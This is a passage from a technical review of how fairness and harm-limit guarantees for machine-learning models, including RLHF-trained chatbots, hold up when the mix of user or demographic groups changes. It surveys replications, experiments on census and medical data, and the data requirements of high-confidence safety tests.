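The last column of the table shows how this affects a safety test, by giving roughly the amount that the test must add to the measured gap. The calculation assumes that half of each dataset is available for the test, that the constraint is demographic parity between two equally large groups of S, and that the model favours exactly half of each group. It also assumes that the test bounds the two groups' rates separately and gives each bound half of the 5% failure probability.

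| Dataset | People | Effective sample size | Margin in the safety test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 48,842 | about 32,600 (n/1.5) | about 2 percentage points |
| Brazilian exams | 43,303 | about 940 (n/46) | about 13 percentage points |

With a tolerance of 5 points, a perfectly fair model would normally pass on Adult and be refused on the Brazilian data. The two explanations for refusals therefore overlap, because how strict a tolerance is depends on how precisely the gap can be measured in each dataset. These figures are rough and don't establish how much of the refusal rate came from the small group.

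An experiment could test whether the small group causes the refusals on the Brazilian data by keeping the tolerance fixed and lowering the group's upper limit from 30% to 10%. The effective sample size would then be about n/5.8 and the margin about 4.5 points. If refusals became much rarer, the small group would be the likely cause.

More data would also help, but the Brazilian dataset would need about 1.5 million students to match the effective sample size of Adult.

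Giving a few people so much weight also creates a less obvious risk. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest group, so a model that gives everyone in that group an unfavourable prediction is much easier to certify than one that tries to distinguish between them. An algorithm that searches for models likely to pass the safety test could therefore favour those that reject the whole group. If men and women in the group are all rejected, a comparison between the sexes may not reveal the problem, and overall accuracy on the training population would hardly change because the group is so small. A university that uses Shifty with a wide Q should check the predictions for its smallest groups separately.

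### Two replications

Two groups of researchers repeated the Shifty experiments in 2023, and both published their results in ReScience C, a journal for replications. They agree that Shifty's models stayed fair but appear to disagree about accuracy.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code with small adjustments on the same datasets and settings, which took 80 hours of computing. Their results were close to the originals and supported the fairness guarantee, but could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a diabetes dataset and a small neural network. In the summary accompanying their code, they report that Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate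 than the other fairness methods.

Agafonov and colleagues interpret the original paper as claiming that the loss is minor, so they count the 3% loss as strong support for it. Buchner and colleagues interpret it as claiming that there is no loss once Shifty has enough data. The two replications could therefore have found similar accuracy and still reached opposite verdicts.

Some loss of accuracy is expected, since a larger candidate set leaves fewer models to choose from. The methods compared with Shifty also often became unfair after the shift. If the specification matters, being 3% less accurate than a model that breaks it is a minor drawback.

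Even this figure may not measure the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because Shifty and the other methods used different classifiers and optimisers, as Buchner and colleagues point out. Shifty uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser that tries many random variations of a model and concentrates on the better ones. It works without the gradients that most training relies on, but it needs more time, computing power and data. Some of the lost accuracy might therefore come from a weaker search. A cleaner comparison would run Shifty twice with the same classifier and optimiser, once with the full candidate set and once with a set containing only the training population.

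In their replication, Agafonov and colleagues did not find enough evidence to conclude that more training data stops Shifty from returning No Solution Found. This fits the calculation for the Brazilian data, where even the full dataset is equivalent to fewer than a thousand people in the most demanding population. It's also possible that in some experiments no useful model meets the specification throughout Q, in which case more data would never help. In another replication, Buchner and colleagues also varied the width of the intervals to see how sensitive Shifty is to the size of the candidate set.

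Both replications built on the original code, so they are better at detecting lucky results than programming mistakes. An error in how the code measures unfairness would affect all three sets of results. Buchner and colleagues found the code complex and sparsely documented, and had difficulty checking that each part did what it should. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. They could not compare exact numbers because the original paper reported its results only as graphs. They published their own raw results to make such comparisons easier for others.

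### Shifty with stricter tolerances

A later comparison was much less favourable to Shifty. Taturyan and colleagues compared it with their own method, which blends classifiers to keep the overall rate of favourable decisions near a target. They used Adult and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. Each experiment used ten random seeds, and the tolerances ranged from 0.5 to 15 percentage points.

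Shifty's models had small gaps between groups in every experiment, which again supports the fairness claim. But their accuracy stayed close to 50% on COMPAS, and on Adult it was up to 30 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. At some tolerances, Shifty returned No Solution Found for up to five of the ten seeds. Taturyan and colleagues left those seeds out, so some averages include only five models.

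The strictest tolerance would be very hard to meet for any method that has to prove its models fair. Suppose a model favours exactly half of each group. With the same kind of bounds as before, certifying that the gap is at most 0.5 points requires about 150,000 people per group, more than either dataset contains. A tolerance of 5 points requires about 1,500, and one of 15 points fewer than 200. When the tolerance is very strict, only models that give nearly everyone the same prediction can pass, because their rates hardly vary from sample to sample. On COMPAS, where somewhat under half of the defendants reoffend, such a model would have an accuracy near 50%.

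This can't fully explain the result on Adult. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right that often. It also has identical rates in every group, so Shifty could certify it at any tolerance. Ordinary classifiers reach about 85% on Adult, and a drop of 30 points leaves about 55%, far below the trivial model. The guarantee therefore did not require accuracy that low. Shifty's search may sometimes have settled on predicting a high income for nearly everyone, which is equally fair but right only about 24% of the time.

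Shifty was also slow. A typical run on Adult took 178 seconds under demographic parity, compared with about 10 seconds for the blending method and 6 for a standard method that trains under a fairness constraint.

These experiments show little about Shifty's protection against demographic shift, since S and T were the same attribute and an ordinary Seldonian guarantee would also have held after the shift. They do show that Shifty's accuracy can range from close to that of other methods to worse than useless, depending on the tolerance and how well the search works.

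### Holding the overall rate near a target

Taturyan and colleagues mainly tested how the overall rate of favourable decisions changes with the population mix. They trained each model once, then reweighted the test data to simulate different mixes of two groups. Their main measure, the deployment gap, compares the overall rate with the target when the population consists entirely of one group or the other, and takes the larger distance. By the corner rule, no mix of the two groups can produce a rate further from the target.

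Under demographic parity, the target was the average prediction of an ordinary classifier on the training data. Under equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups, the target was an average of the groups' true-positive rates. The rates of ordinary classifiers changed a lot as the demographic mix changed. Methods that enforce fairness in the training population sometimes kept the rate fairly steady, but far from the target. The blending method had the smallest deployment gap in every experiment, by a wide margin.

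The method leads partly because it is the only one compared that tries to stay close to the target, and because Taturyan and colleagues chose some of its settings by minimising the deployment gap on validation data. The result shows that the method works as intended when the simulated population follows its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the other methods are worse at the tasks they were built for.

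The loss of accuracy varied. On Adult under equal opportunity, all the methods in the main comparison, which excluded Shifty, had accuracies within half a percentage point of one another. On COMPAS, the blending method offered a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the standard alternatives.

Taturyan and colleagues added 20 classifiers to the set that the method blends, training them on data in which they had flipped some of the labels in one group. On Adult, the method still lost accuracy under demographic parity, but the additions prevented a collapse. They made no visible difference under equal opportunity. If every classifier in the set favours the same group by a similar amount, no combination of them removes the gap. The method can then shrink the gap only by giving more weight to its two constant classifiers, which lowers accuracy because they ignore the features. Some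 of the added classifiers favour the other group, so the method can cancel the gap while still using the features. On COMPAS, the additions reduced accuracy at the strictest tolerances under demographic parity, so the final version leaves them out there.

The choice of target affects accuracy much more than stability. In a further test on Adult with 25 targets between 5% and 95%, the deployment gap was always well below that of an ordinary classifier. Accuracy was highest when the target was close to the ordinary classifier's own rate, and fell to that of a constant classifier at the extremes. A university with places for 60% of its applicants can therefore keep its admission rate steady at 60%, but if only 20% of applicants would do well, many of the places will go to students who won't.

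Taturyan and colleagues also replaced their constraint with an objective in the style of group DRO, which minimises the worst loss over the mixes plus a penalty for the gap between groups. The resulting rates were nearly constant across mixes but missed the target, which makes them of little use to a university with a fixed number of places. On COMPAS under demographic parity, the fairest version was a constant classifier whose rate varied between seeds.

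### Reweighting individuals instead of groups

Mandal and colleagues instead simulated changes in population by keeping the group proportions fixed and changing the weights of individuals. They started with a COMPAS classifier produced by an existing fairness method. Its demographic parity gap between Black and white defendants was at most 2 percentage points on the original data but at least 20 points after the reweighting, even though the distribution of each feature, taken separately, looked almost the same as before.

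The main experiments used four datasets of about 2,000 examples each: COMPAS, a balanced subset of Adult, records of law students, and crime statistics for US communities. Mandal and colleagues split each dataset at random five times, each time holding out 20% of the examples (about 400) for testing. They then found the reweighting of the test set that made the classifier most unfair, without changing any example's weight by more than a fraction ε.

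As ε grew, their classifier's unfairness increased more slowly than the other methods' on most datasets. Its accuracy on the original, unweighted test data fell by at most 5–10%. Its fairness on those data was almost the same as the other methods', except on COMPAS, where it differed by up to 12%.

A short calculation helps to explain the loss of accuracy. Let r_s be the rate of favourable decisions in group s. The adversary gives more weight to favourable decisions in the group that already has the higher rate and less weight to them in the other group. For a classifier that makes definite decisions, the worst demographic parity gap is then

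original gap + ε Σ_s min(r_s, 1 − r_s),

where the sum covers the two groups. If the classifier favours half of each group, weights that vary by 20% are enough to create a gap of 20 points, however fair the classifier was at first. That is about the size of the change in the COMPAS example.

Under the formula, a deterministic classifier can slow the growth of the gap only by making the same decision for most people in a group. A randomised classifier like that of Mandal and colleagues can also give people more similar chances of a favourable decision. Both approaches distinguish less between individuals, which tends to reduce accuracy. For equalized odds, the same formula applies to the true- and false-positive rates. In this case, a more accurate classifier is also more robust, because making few errors keeps these rates near 0% or 100%, which limits how much the adversary can widen the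 gap.

For the same limit on weights, changing group proportions does much less damage than reweighting individuals. The model with false-positive rates of 10% in A and 30% in B has an overall rate of 16% when B makes up 30% of the relevant women. If everyone in a group must have the same weight and no weight may change by more than 20%, B can grow only to 36%, which raises the overall rate to 17.2%. An adversary who can reweight individuals can raise it to 19.2% by giving more weight to the women whom the model misjudges. Mandal and colleagues therefore tested a harsher kind of change than demographic shift, and a method that does poorly on their test might still cope well with a new mix of groups.

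## Experiments with language systems

A language model answers users' requests, or prompts. The population is a mix of users or of prompts, and T might be the user's country or the kind of prompt. Within-group invariance requires that the people in each group keep sending the same sorts of prompts and judging answers the same way.

Suppose the university gives applicants a chatbot and allows at most 1% of its answers to be harmful. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.5% of ordinary requests and 4% of sensitive ones, such as requests about self-harm. If 5% of requests are sensitive, the overall rate is 0.675% and the chatbot is safe. If that share grows to 20%, the overall rate is 1.2% and the chatbot is unsafe.

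The university could instead limit the share of dissatisfied users in each group. It would then not need to forecast the demographic mix, but it would have to show that even the smallest group is within the limit.

Research on training language models has mostly used either a safety specification or a set of groups, but not both.

### A limit on harm for one mix of prompts

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a Seldonian version of this procedure called HC-RLHF.

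They collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm, and train a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. If c(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x, the cost model predicts that people will judge y more harmful than y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(c(x, y′) − c(x, y))).

The specification limits the average cost of the chatbot's answers:

g(θ) = E[c(x, y)] − τ.

Like Shifty, HC-RLHF trains on one part of the prompts and runs its safety test on the other. Training makes the chatbot helpful while keeping the average cost, plus a multiple of its standard deviation, below τ. This margin makes the chatbot more likely to pass the test, which checks a high-confidence upper bound on the average cost.

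Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF, which limits the same average but has no confidence margin or safety test. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 new prompts from the two versions of LLaMA3.2-3B. It rated the HC-RLHF version's answer more helpful in 55 cases and the Safe RLHF version's in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred the HC-RLHF version in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF version in 29.

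To measure the failure rate, they ran 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training examples and δ = 10%. None returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would rule out failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the promised limit of 10%. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials are weak evidence that the test would catch an unsafe model.

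Another experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B and five limits τ between 0 and −12, where lower is stricter, with one run for each. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF met all five. The paper's pseudocode always compares the upper bound with zero, so enforcing a stricter limit would require subtracting τ from the costs.

It is also unclear what a cost of zero means. The cost model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the cost of every answer does not change its predictions. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, which helps fix a zero point. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its guarantee applies to a score whose relation to actual harm still has to be checked.

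Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They describe two ways this assumption could fail. Harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common, which is a demographic shift if T is the kind of prompt. Users may also rephrase their requests to evade detection, which breaks within-group invariance. HC-RLHF has no candidate set, so its guarantee covers neither case.

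A later method called RAD addresses a different weakness, which is that a chatbot with a low average harm score can still give a few very harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the chatbot's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. RAD was more robust than the baselines in tests of harmlessness on unfamiliar data, but this experimental result does not guarantee robustness for a stated set of populations.

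### User groups without a limit on harm

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from the groups instead. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, let

h = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)],

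where π is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−βh)), which falls as training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. The constant β sets the scale.

Group-robust preference optimisation applies the group DRO objective to this loss, with all mixtures of the groups as the candidate set. The prompt includes the user's group, so the chatbot can answer the same question differently for different groups.

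Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss variant of robust training on Gemma-2B, using data from the survey GlobalOpinionQA. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples each. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst group than ordinary training, and the countries' losses were closer together.

Small group size was probably not the main problem. The two worst groups were the second and fifth, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries. Japan had the most data, and Egypt had nearly as much as Nigeria. In the same researchers' simulations, giving extra weight to small groups helped when the groups differed only in size, but it can't help when groups of equal size differ in difficulty.

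The survey test also treats each country's most popular answer as the whole country's preference. A chatbot can therefore score well while ignoring a large minority in each country.

A group that is rare in the training data poses a further difficulty. MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a reward model for each group and then improves the chatbot for the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested it in *SharedRep-RLHF* with a minority that made up 1% to 20% of the training data, and compared it with their own method, in which the reward models share a layer trained on everyone's data.

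In the film-review task, the majority wants short text and the minority wants short, positive text. In the mathematics task, both groups want correct answers, but the majority prefers brief ones and the minority prefers detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share of training data | Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared layer |
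| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the true preferences gave 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The worst-group objective doesn't depend on the minority's share, so the worse results at small shares come from poor estimates of the minority's preferences. Sharing a layer helps most when the minority is small, but with a 20% minority it made the mathematics score slightly worse.

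Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, narrow the candidate set and also allow for changes within groups. If p_t is group t's share in training, the mixtures must satisfy

½ Σ_t |q_t − p_t| ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, the share of sensitive requests to the chatbot could rise from 5% to 10%. TPO also guards against small changes in the numerical representation of each prompt, and against a fraction of people's preferences being reversed.

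Jian and Yang sorted data about emotions into six clusters and changed the mix of clusters at test time. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO's accuracy in the worst cluster was 81.7%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary DPO. Protecting only against changes in the mix gave 76.8%, little better than DPO, while protecting only against changes in prompts gave 80.4%.

These figures are a poor test of demographic shift. A change in the mix alone should not affect accuracy in the worst cluster, yet TPO's fell 3.4 points, from 85.1% to 81.7%. Small test samples could explain the drop, or the clusters themselves may have changed.

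None of these methods requires the worst group's result to be good enough. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, come closer, with a guarantee that holds for every listed group at once with probability 1 − δ. It compares each group's welfare, meaning its members' average satisfaction with their answers, with what the best fixed choice of answers could give that group. With enough data, the ratio of the best welfare to the actual welfare is at most about

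(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where β now measures how reliably users choose the answer they prefer. At β = 1 the limit is 1.08. At β = 5, where users pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, it is 2.53, so a group might get only 39% of the best welfare available to it.

In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues' method had an average ratio of 1.08 in the worst group, against 1.28 for a method that ignores groups. They assume that the training users come from the deployment population, but the method's guarantee should still hold if the mix of groups changes and each group's members stay the same. The method can't put a fixed limit on dissatisfaction or harm, because even the best available answers may be bad.

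### When more requests are out of scope

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold. In one task, the system routes users' requests to the right category. The specification requires its precision, the share of answered requests it gets right, to be at least 90%. A test on labelled data sets the threshold for each group of categories, and the system doesn't answer requests in a group if no threshold passes the test.

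Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, made up 6.25% of the original data. When Priye and colleagues raised that share to 30%, precision with the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the test data to the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%, below the target.

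Exact reweighting corresponds to a candidate set with one population. By the corner rule, thresholds that meet the target when 30% of requests are out of scope should also meet it at any lower share, because removing out-of-scope requests removes mostly errors. An operator who knows only that the share will stay below 30% could therefore use the same thresholds, but would accept fewer answers even in normal periods.

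Changes within groups did more damage. For example, a university might move housing enquiries to another office, so the same question should now be sent somewhere else. Priye and colleagues simulated this kind of change by turning a fraction of confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting can't correct for it, because every kind of request is as common as before.

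At a severity of 5%, resetting the thresholds with new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, no threshold passed and the system answered nothing. At a severity of 2.5%, a monitor that labelled 5% of requests detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

An operator can also cause the change by altering the model's instructions. Salem, Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold to keep a model's error rate below 10% and then changed the instructions to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold, which needs only a few hundred labelled examples, brought it down to 6.7%.

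### Combining a harm limit with a candidate set

To give the chatbot an HC-RLHF-style guarantee for several mixes of requests, the university would first have to record each test prompt's group and specify a candidate set of mixes. For example, it might expect between 5% and 10% of requests to be sensitive.

It would then need a measure of harm that is comparable across groups. HC-RLHF's cost model is unsuitable because adding 3 to the cost of every answer to a sensitive prompt would change none of the model's predictions, but would raise the average cost, and by more when sensitive prompts are common. A simple solution is to have people label each answer as harmful or not. The specification is then a cap on an average, so the corner rule applies.

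Training would impose the limit, with a margin like HC-RLHF's, at both corners, 5% and 10%, and increase the penalty at the corner where the chatbot currently exceeds it most. The safety test would reweight the test prompts to each corner and return the chatbot only if it passed at both. Each test can use the full failure probability δ, because an unsafe chatbot exceeds the limit at one or both corners and would have to pass the test there to be returned, which happens with probability at most δ.

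The main drawback is the amount of data the test needs. At 10% sensitive requests, the example chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is 0.85%, which is within the 1% limit. With 4,000 test prompts, 5% of them sensitive, the 95% upper bound would typically be about 1.13%, so the chatbot would usually fail the test despite being safe. To bring the typical bound down to 1%, the university would need about 14,300 prompts in the same proportions, or about 8,300 if a quarter of them were sensitive. It is often feasible to collect more prompts of a rare kind for a chatbot, but the university can't create more past applicants from a small group.

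Setting a separate error limit for every group can require far more data. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered examples to have an 80% chance of passing a 10% limit. With fifty groups, each group needs 450 examples, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%.

As of December 2026, no published method appears to train a language model to meet a harm limit with high confidence across a stated set of user or request mixes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors to Safe RLHF that change the form of the cost limit or how it is enforced, but none of its descriptions includes a set of possible prompt mixes.

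The closest existing work, *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), tests a list of candidate instructions for a finished model and keeps those whose risk is below a chosen limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, an operator could require at least 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score below 0.05. The paper extends some of its risk bounds to deployment populations that differ from the test population. However, the method can only select from the listed instructions. If none of them makes the model safe enough, it cannot train a better one.

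## Evidence from real changes in population

A guarantee over Q protects a university's later applicants only if their racial mix lies in Q and the applicants within each racial group resemble the earlier ones. Simulated changes satisfy both conditions by design, so evidence on whether they hold in practice has to come from models trained in one place or year and tested in another.

Methods that do well on simulated changes can fail on real ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Its collection of ten datasets distinguishes two kinds of real change. In the first, the only kind that can be a demographic shift, the deployment population contains the same groups as the training data in new proportions. In the second, it contains new groups, such as the patients of a hospital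 that contributed no training data.

Many real changes alter both the mix of groups and the data within each group. In one of the ten tasks, classifying land use from satellite images, a model's accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If Africa's share of the images rose by ten percentage points and the Americas' share fell by the same amount, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.3 points. But the test images also come from later years than the training images, so accuracy within each region may have changed too.

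Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the change in population greatly reduced accuracy. They left out others where it made little difference, including one on weapons possession across races and locations, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often real changes matter.

### Census data across states and years

Most of the evidence on tabular data comes from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turned the survey into five prediction tasks. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task, intended to replace the Adult dataset, is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

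These data allow a simple test of within-group invariance. When S and T are the same attribute, a demographic shift leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged. So if a model's gap between racial groups differs across two populations by more than sampling error, the distribution within at least one racial group must also differ.

Ding and colleagues trained income models on one state and tested them on the 49 others. Accuracy and the racial gap varied substantially and could move in either direction. Models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. A different racial mix cannot cause that violation, so within-group invariance fails between states when T is race. For example, Black residents of two states may differ in age, education and occupation.

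The results were better over time than between states. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gap stayed essentially constant, both for an ordinary model and after each of three fairness methods. They report similar results for their other tasks and fairness criteria. A university that keeps using its model on later applicants is closer to this case than to a move between states.

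But demographic parity depends only on the model's predictions, so the gap can stay constant even if the labels change. The fall in accuracy suggests that the labels did change, because the national racial mix changes little in four years. Inflation is a likely reason. The threshold stayed at $50,000 while wages rose, so people with the same job and education became more likely to exceed it. About 24% of the people in Adult's source population earned more than $50,000 in 1994, compared with about 37% in the 2018 census task, although the comparison is rough because the two surveys differ. Such a change could affect a specification that limits false positives or false negatives, even if it does not affect demographic parity.

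Changes in individual states may also cancel out, leaving the national gap constant. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to the same state in 2018, with sex as the fairness attribute. They found that the gap between women and men can grow while accuracy falls. In small states, some of this may be due to chance.

They also measured which variables had changed, using a test that gives each variable a divergence score.

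| Variable | Between states | Within states, 2014 to 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0.255 | below 0.01 |
| Sex | 0.036 | below 0.01 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.036 | below 0.01 |
| Class of worker | 0.027 | below 0.01 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

States differ far more in racial mix than in anything else, and robust methods are built for this kind of change. Working hours and type of employment also differ between states. Between 2014 and 2018, however, the racial mix hardly changed while the labels did, so a method that guarded against a new racial mix would not have protected against the change in labels. Four years is a short period, and a model in use for twenty might see a large change in mix.

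Taturyan and colleagues used the same survey to test their method for keeping the overall rate of favourable decisions stable. They trained models on data from California and applied them to 11 other states, each with a different share of White residents. Under within-group invariance, models whose rates were almost equal across groups in California should have almost the same overall rate in every state.

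Under the standard fairness methods, rates drifted below the target as the share of White residents rose. A small gap left over from training could explain part of the drift, but differences within groups probably contributed. For example, wages in every racial group may be lower in some of the whiter states than in California. Taturyan and colleagues' method stayed closest to the target in all 11 states, but its rate still varied, which they attribute to the real change not exactly following their theory. In this test, the failure of within-group invariance weakened the method's protection but did not eliminate it.

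### Changes in the link between features and labels

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural changes in five tabular datasets with more than 86,000 model configurations. The most common change was in the probability of each label given the features. They point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, where this probability stays the same.

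Whether this is strong evidence against within-group invariance depends on whether T is one of the features. Suppose that race is not a feature and that, among applicants with a particular exam score, those from group A succeed more often than those from group B. If B's share of the applicants with that score grows, the overall success rate at that score falls. The relationship between features and labels has then changed in the population as a whole but not within either group, and importance weights can correct for the change.

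If race is a feature, a new racial mix alone cannot change the link between features and outcome, because the model already conditions on race. Any change in that link must come from within a group. All five of Ding and colleagues' tasks include age, race and sex as features, so for tasks like these a changed link violates within-group invariance, and reweighting old examples by race cannot correct it.

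### Medical models in new populations

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of why fairness fails to carry over to a new population. The first model it examines, which identifies skin conditions from photographs, was trained on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on US test cases and about 13 points on the Colombian cases.

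The Colombian patients were slightly older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. But a new age mix cannot change the accuracy within each age group, except through changes in who falls inside each age band. To find other causes, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two populations in three steps:

1. They compared patients' age and sex directly.
2. They weighted the patients so that both populations had the same mix of age and sex, and compared how common each condition was.
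3. They balanced age, sex and condition together, and compared the photographs, which they summarised with the output of a model trained on the US data.

When T is the combination of age and sex, the last two steps test within-group invariance. Schrouff and colleagues tried the procedure on random halves of the same dataset, and it gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended.

Both steps revealed differences. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories were more or less common in Colombia than among US patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed between the two countries for patients with the same condition. For example, older women with one type of skin growth typically had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States, though this comparison includes only 18 Colombian cases. A candidate set based on demographic forecasts could not have accounted for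 a difference in how clinics take photographs.

The other 24 categories may have changed. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test can miss real changes when samples are small, so it is better at refuting invariance than at confirming it.

Their second model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients from the general units of one US hospital and tested it on patients from the hospital's cardiac units. The two groups again differed in age and sex, and their other illnesses and treatments differed even among patients of the same age and sex. This test is harder than most because the reason for admission differs between the two kinds of unit and is not an input to the model.

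Schrouff and colleagues then tried to make the model fair across age groups by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds in the general units. In those units, the adjustment reduced the largest accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it widened the gap from about 7 points to 11.4 and roughly tripled the violation of equalized odds, from 0.05 to 0.16.

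A robust method with age as both S and T would not have helped, because the choice of Q makes no difference in that case and the problem lay within the age groups.

### Worst-group training on patient records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used hospital records to test whether group DRO and similar methods improve a model's predictions for the group where it performs worst. They used three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, and five tasks, including predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. They defined groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

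One study compared ordinary training on all patients with several versions of group DRO, separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing the model with the best worst-group result. With few exceptions, these methods did no better than ordinary training overall, in the worst group or in any particular group. When the groups were age bands, group DRO often made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

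The way the methods measure loss probably explains some of this. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a logarithmic loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Deaths are harder to predict where they are more common, so group DRO concentrates on the older group even if the model already does as well there as any model could. Pfohl and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts for how common the outcome is. It did less damage in the age comparisons but did not generally beat ordinary training.

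The study concludes that improving predictions for a particular group may require more data from that group or less noisy data. The test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so the study does not test a change in population. It also provides little evidence about methods that enforce a limit, such as Shifty. Still, it gives hospitals a good reason to compare group DRO with ordinary training before adopting group DRO.

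### Where the limits of Q can come from

The allowed failure probability δ does not cover the possibility that Q is wrong. If within-group invariance holds, the chance of ending up with an unsafe model is at most

δ + Pr(q lies outside Q).

A university that chooses δ = 5% but has only an 80% chance of choosing a Q that contains the real population has a guarantee of 75%, not 95%. Lowering δ to 1% would raise the guarantee only to 79% if the chance that Q misses the real population stayed at 20%.

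Census figures are one source for the limits. They cover whole regions and appear every year, but they describe residents, and the university needs the mix of applicants. Suppose 40% of young people in the region belong to group B, but they apply at half the rate of those in group A. Then B makes up 25% of applicants. A recruitment drive that equalised the application rates would raise this to 40% without any change in the census figures. The university should therefore forecast the population and the application rates separately.

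Past applicants are a more direct source, but the range of past shares is a limited guide to future ones. Even if yearly shares varied randomly around a constant level, next year's share would fall outside the range of the previous n years with probability 2/(n + 1). That is 20% with nine years of records and 5% with 39. If the share is rising steadily, the next value will usually fall outside the past range, so the university should use the size of past changes over periods as long as it plans to use the model.

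Published forecasts can account for known trends, and their past errors show how wide the interval should be, but they can still miss sudden events. Barrainkua and colleagues cite the refugee crisis as one reason the European Union's non-native population changed significantly within a few years. With several groups, the university must also consider all the intervals together. If it uses a separate 95% interval for each of five groups, the chance that all five are right could be as low as 75%.

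Once the university has a draft of Q, it can look at the worst population in it and consider whether such a population could really occur. Thams and colleagues recommend this check, partly because it can reveal a weakness in the model. They also show that a limit that sounds moderate can still allow absurd populations. In their laboratory example, guarding against the worst 20% of patients within each category still means guarding against a hospital that tests only healthy patients.

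### The price of a wider Q

Widening Q reduces accuracy by excluding models that are unsafe for some population in it. It also makes the safety test reject more models that are safe throughout Q, because the test is less precise for populations unlike the training data.

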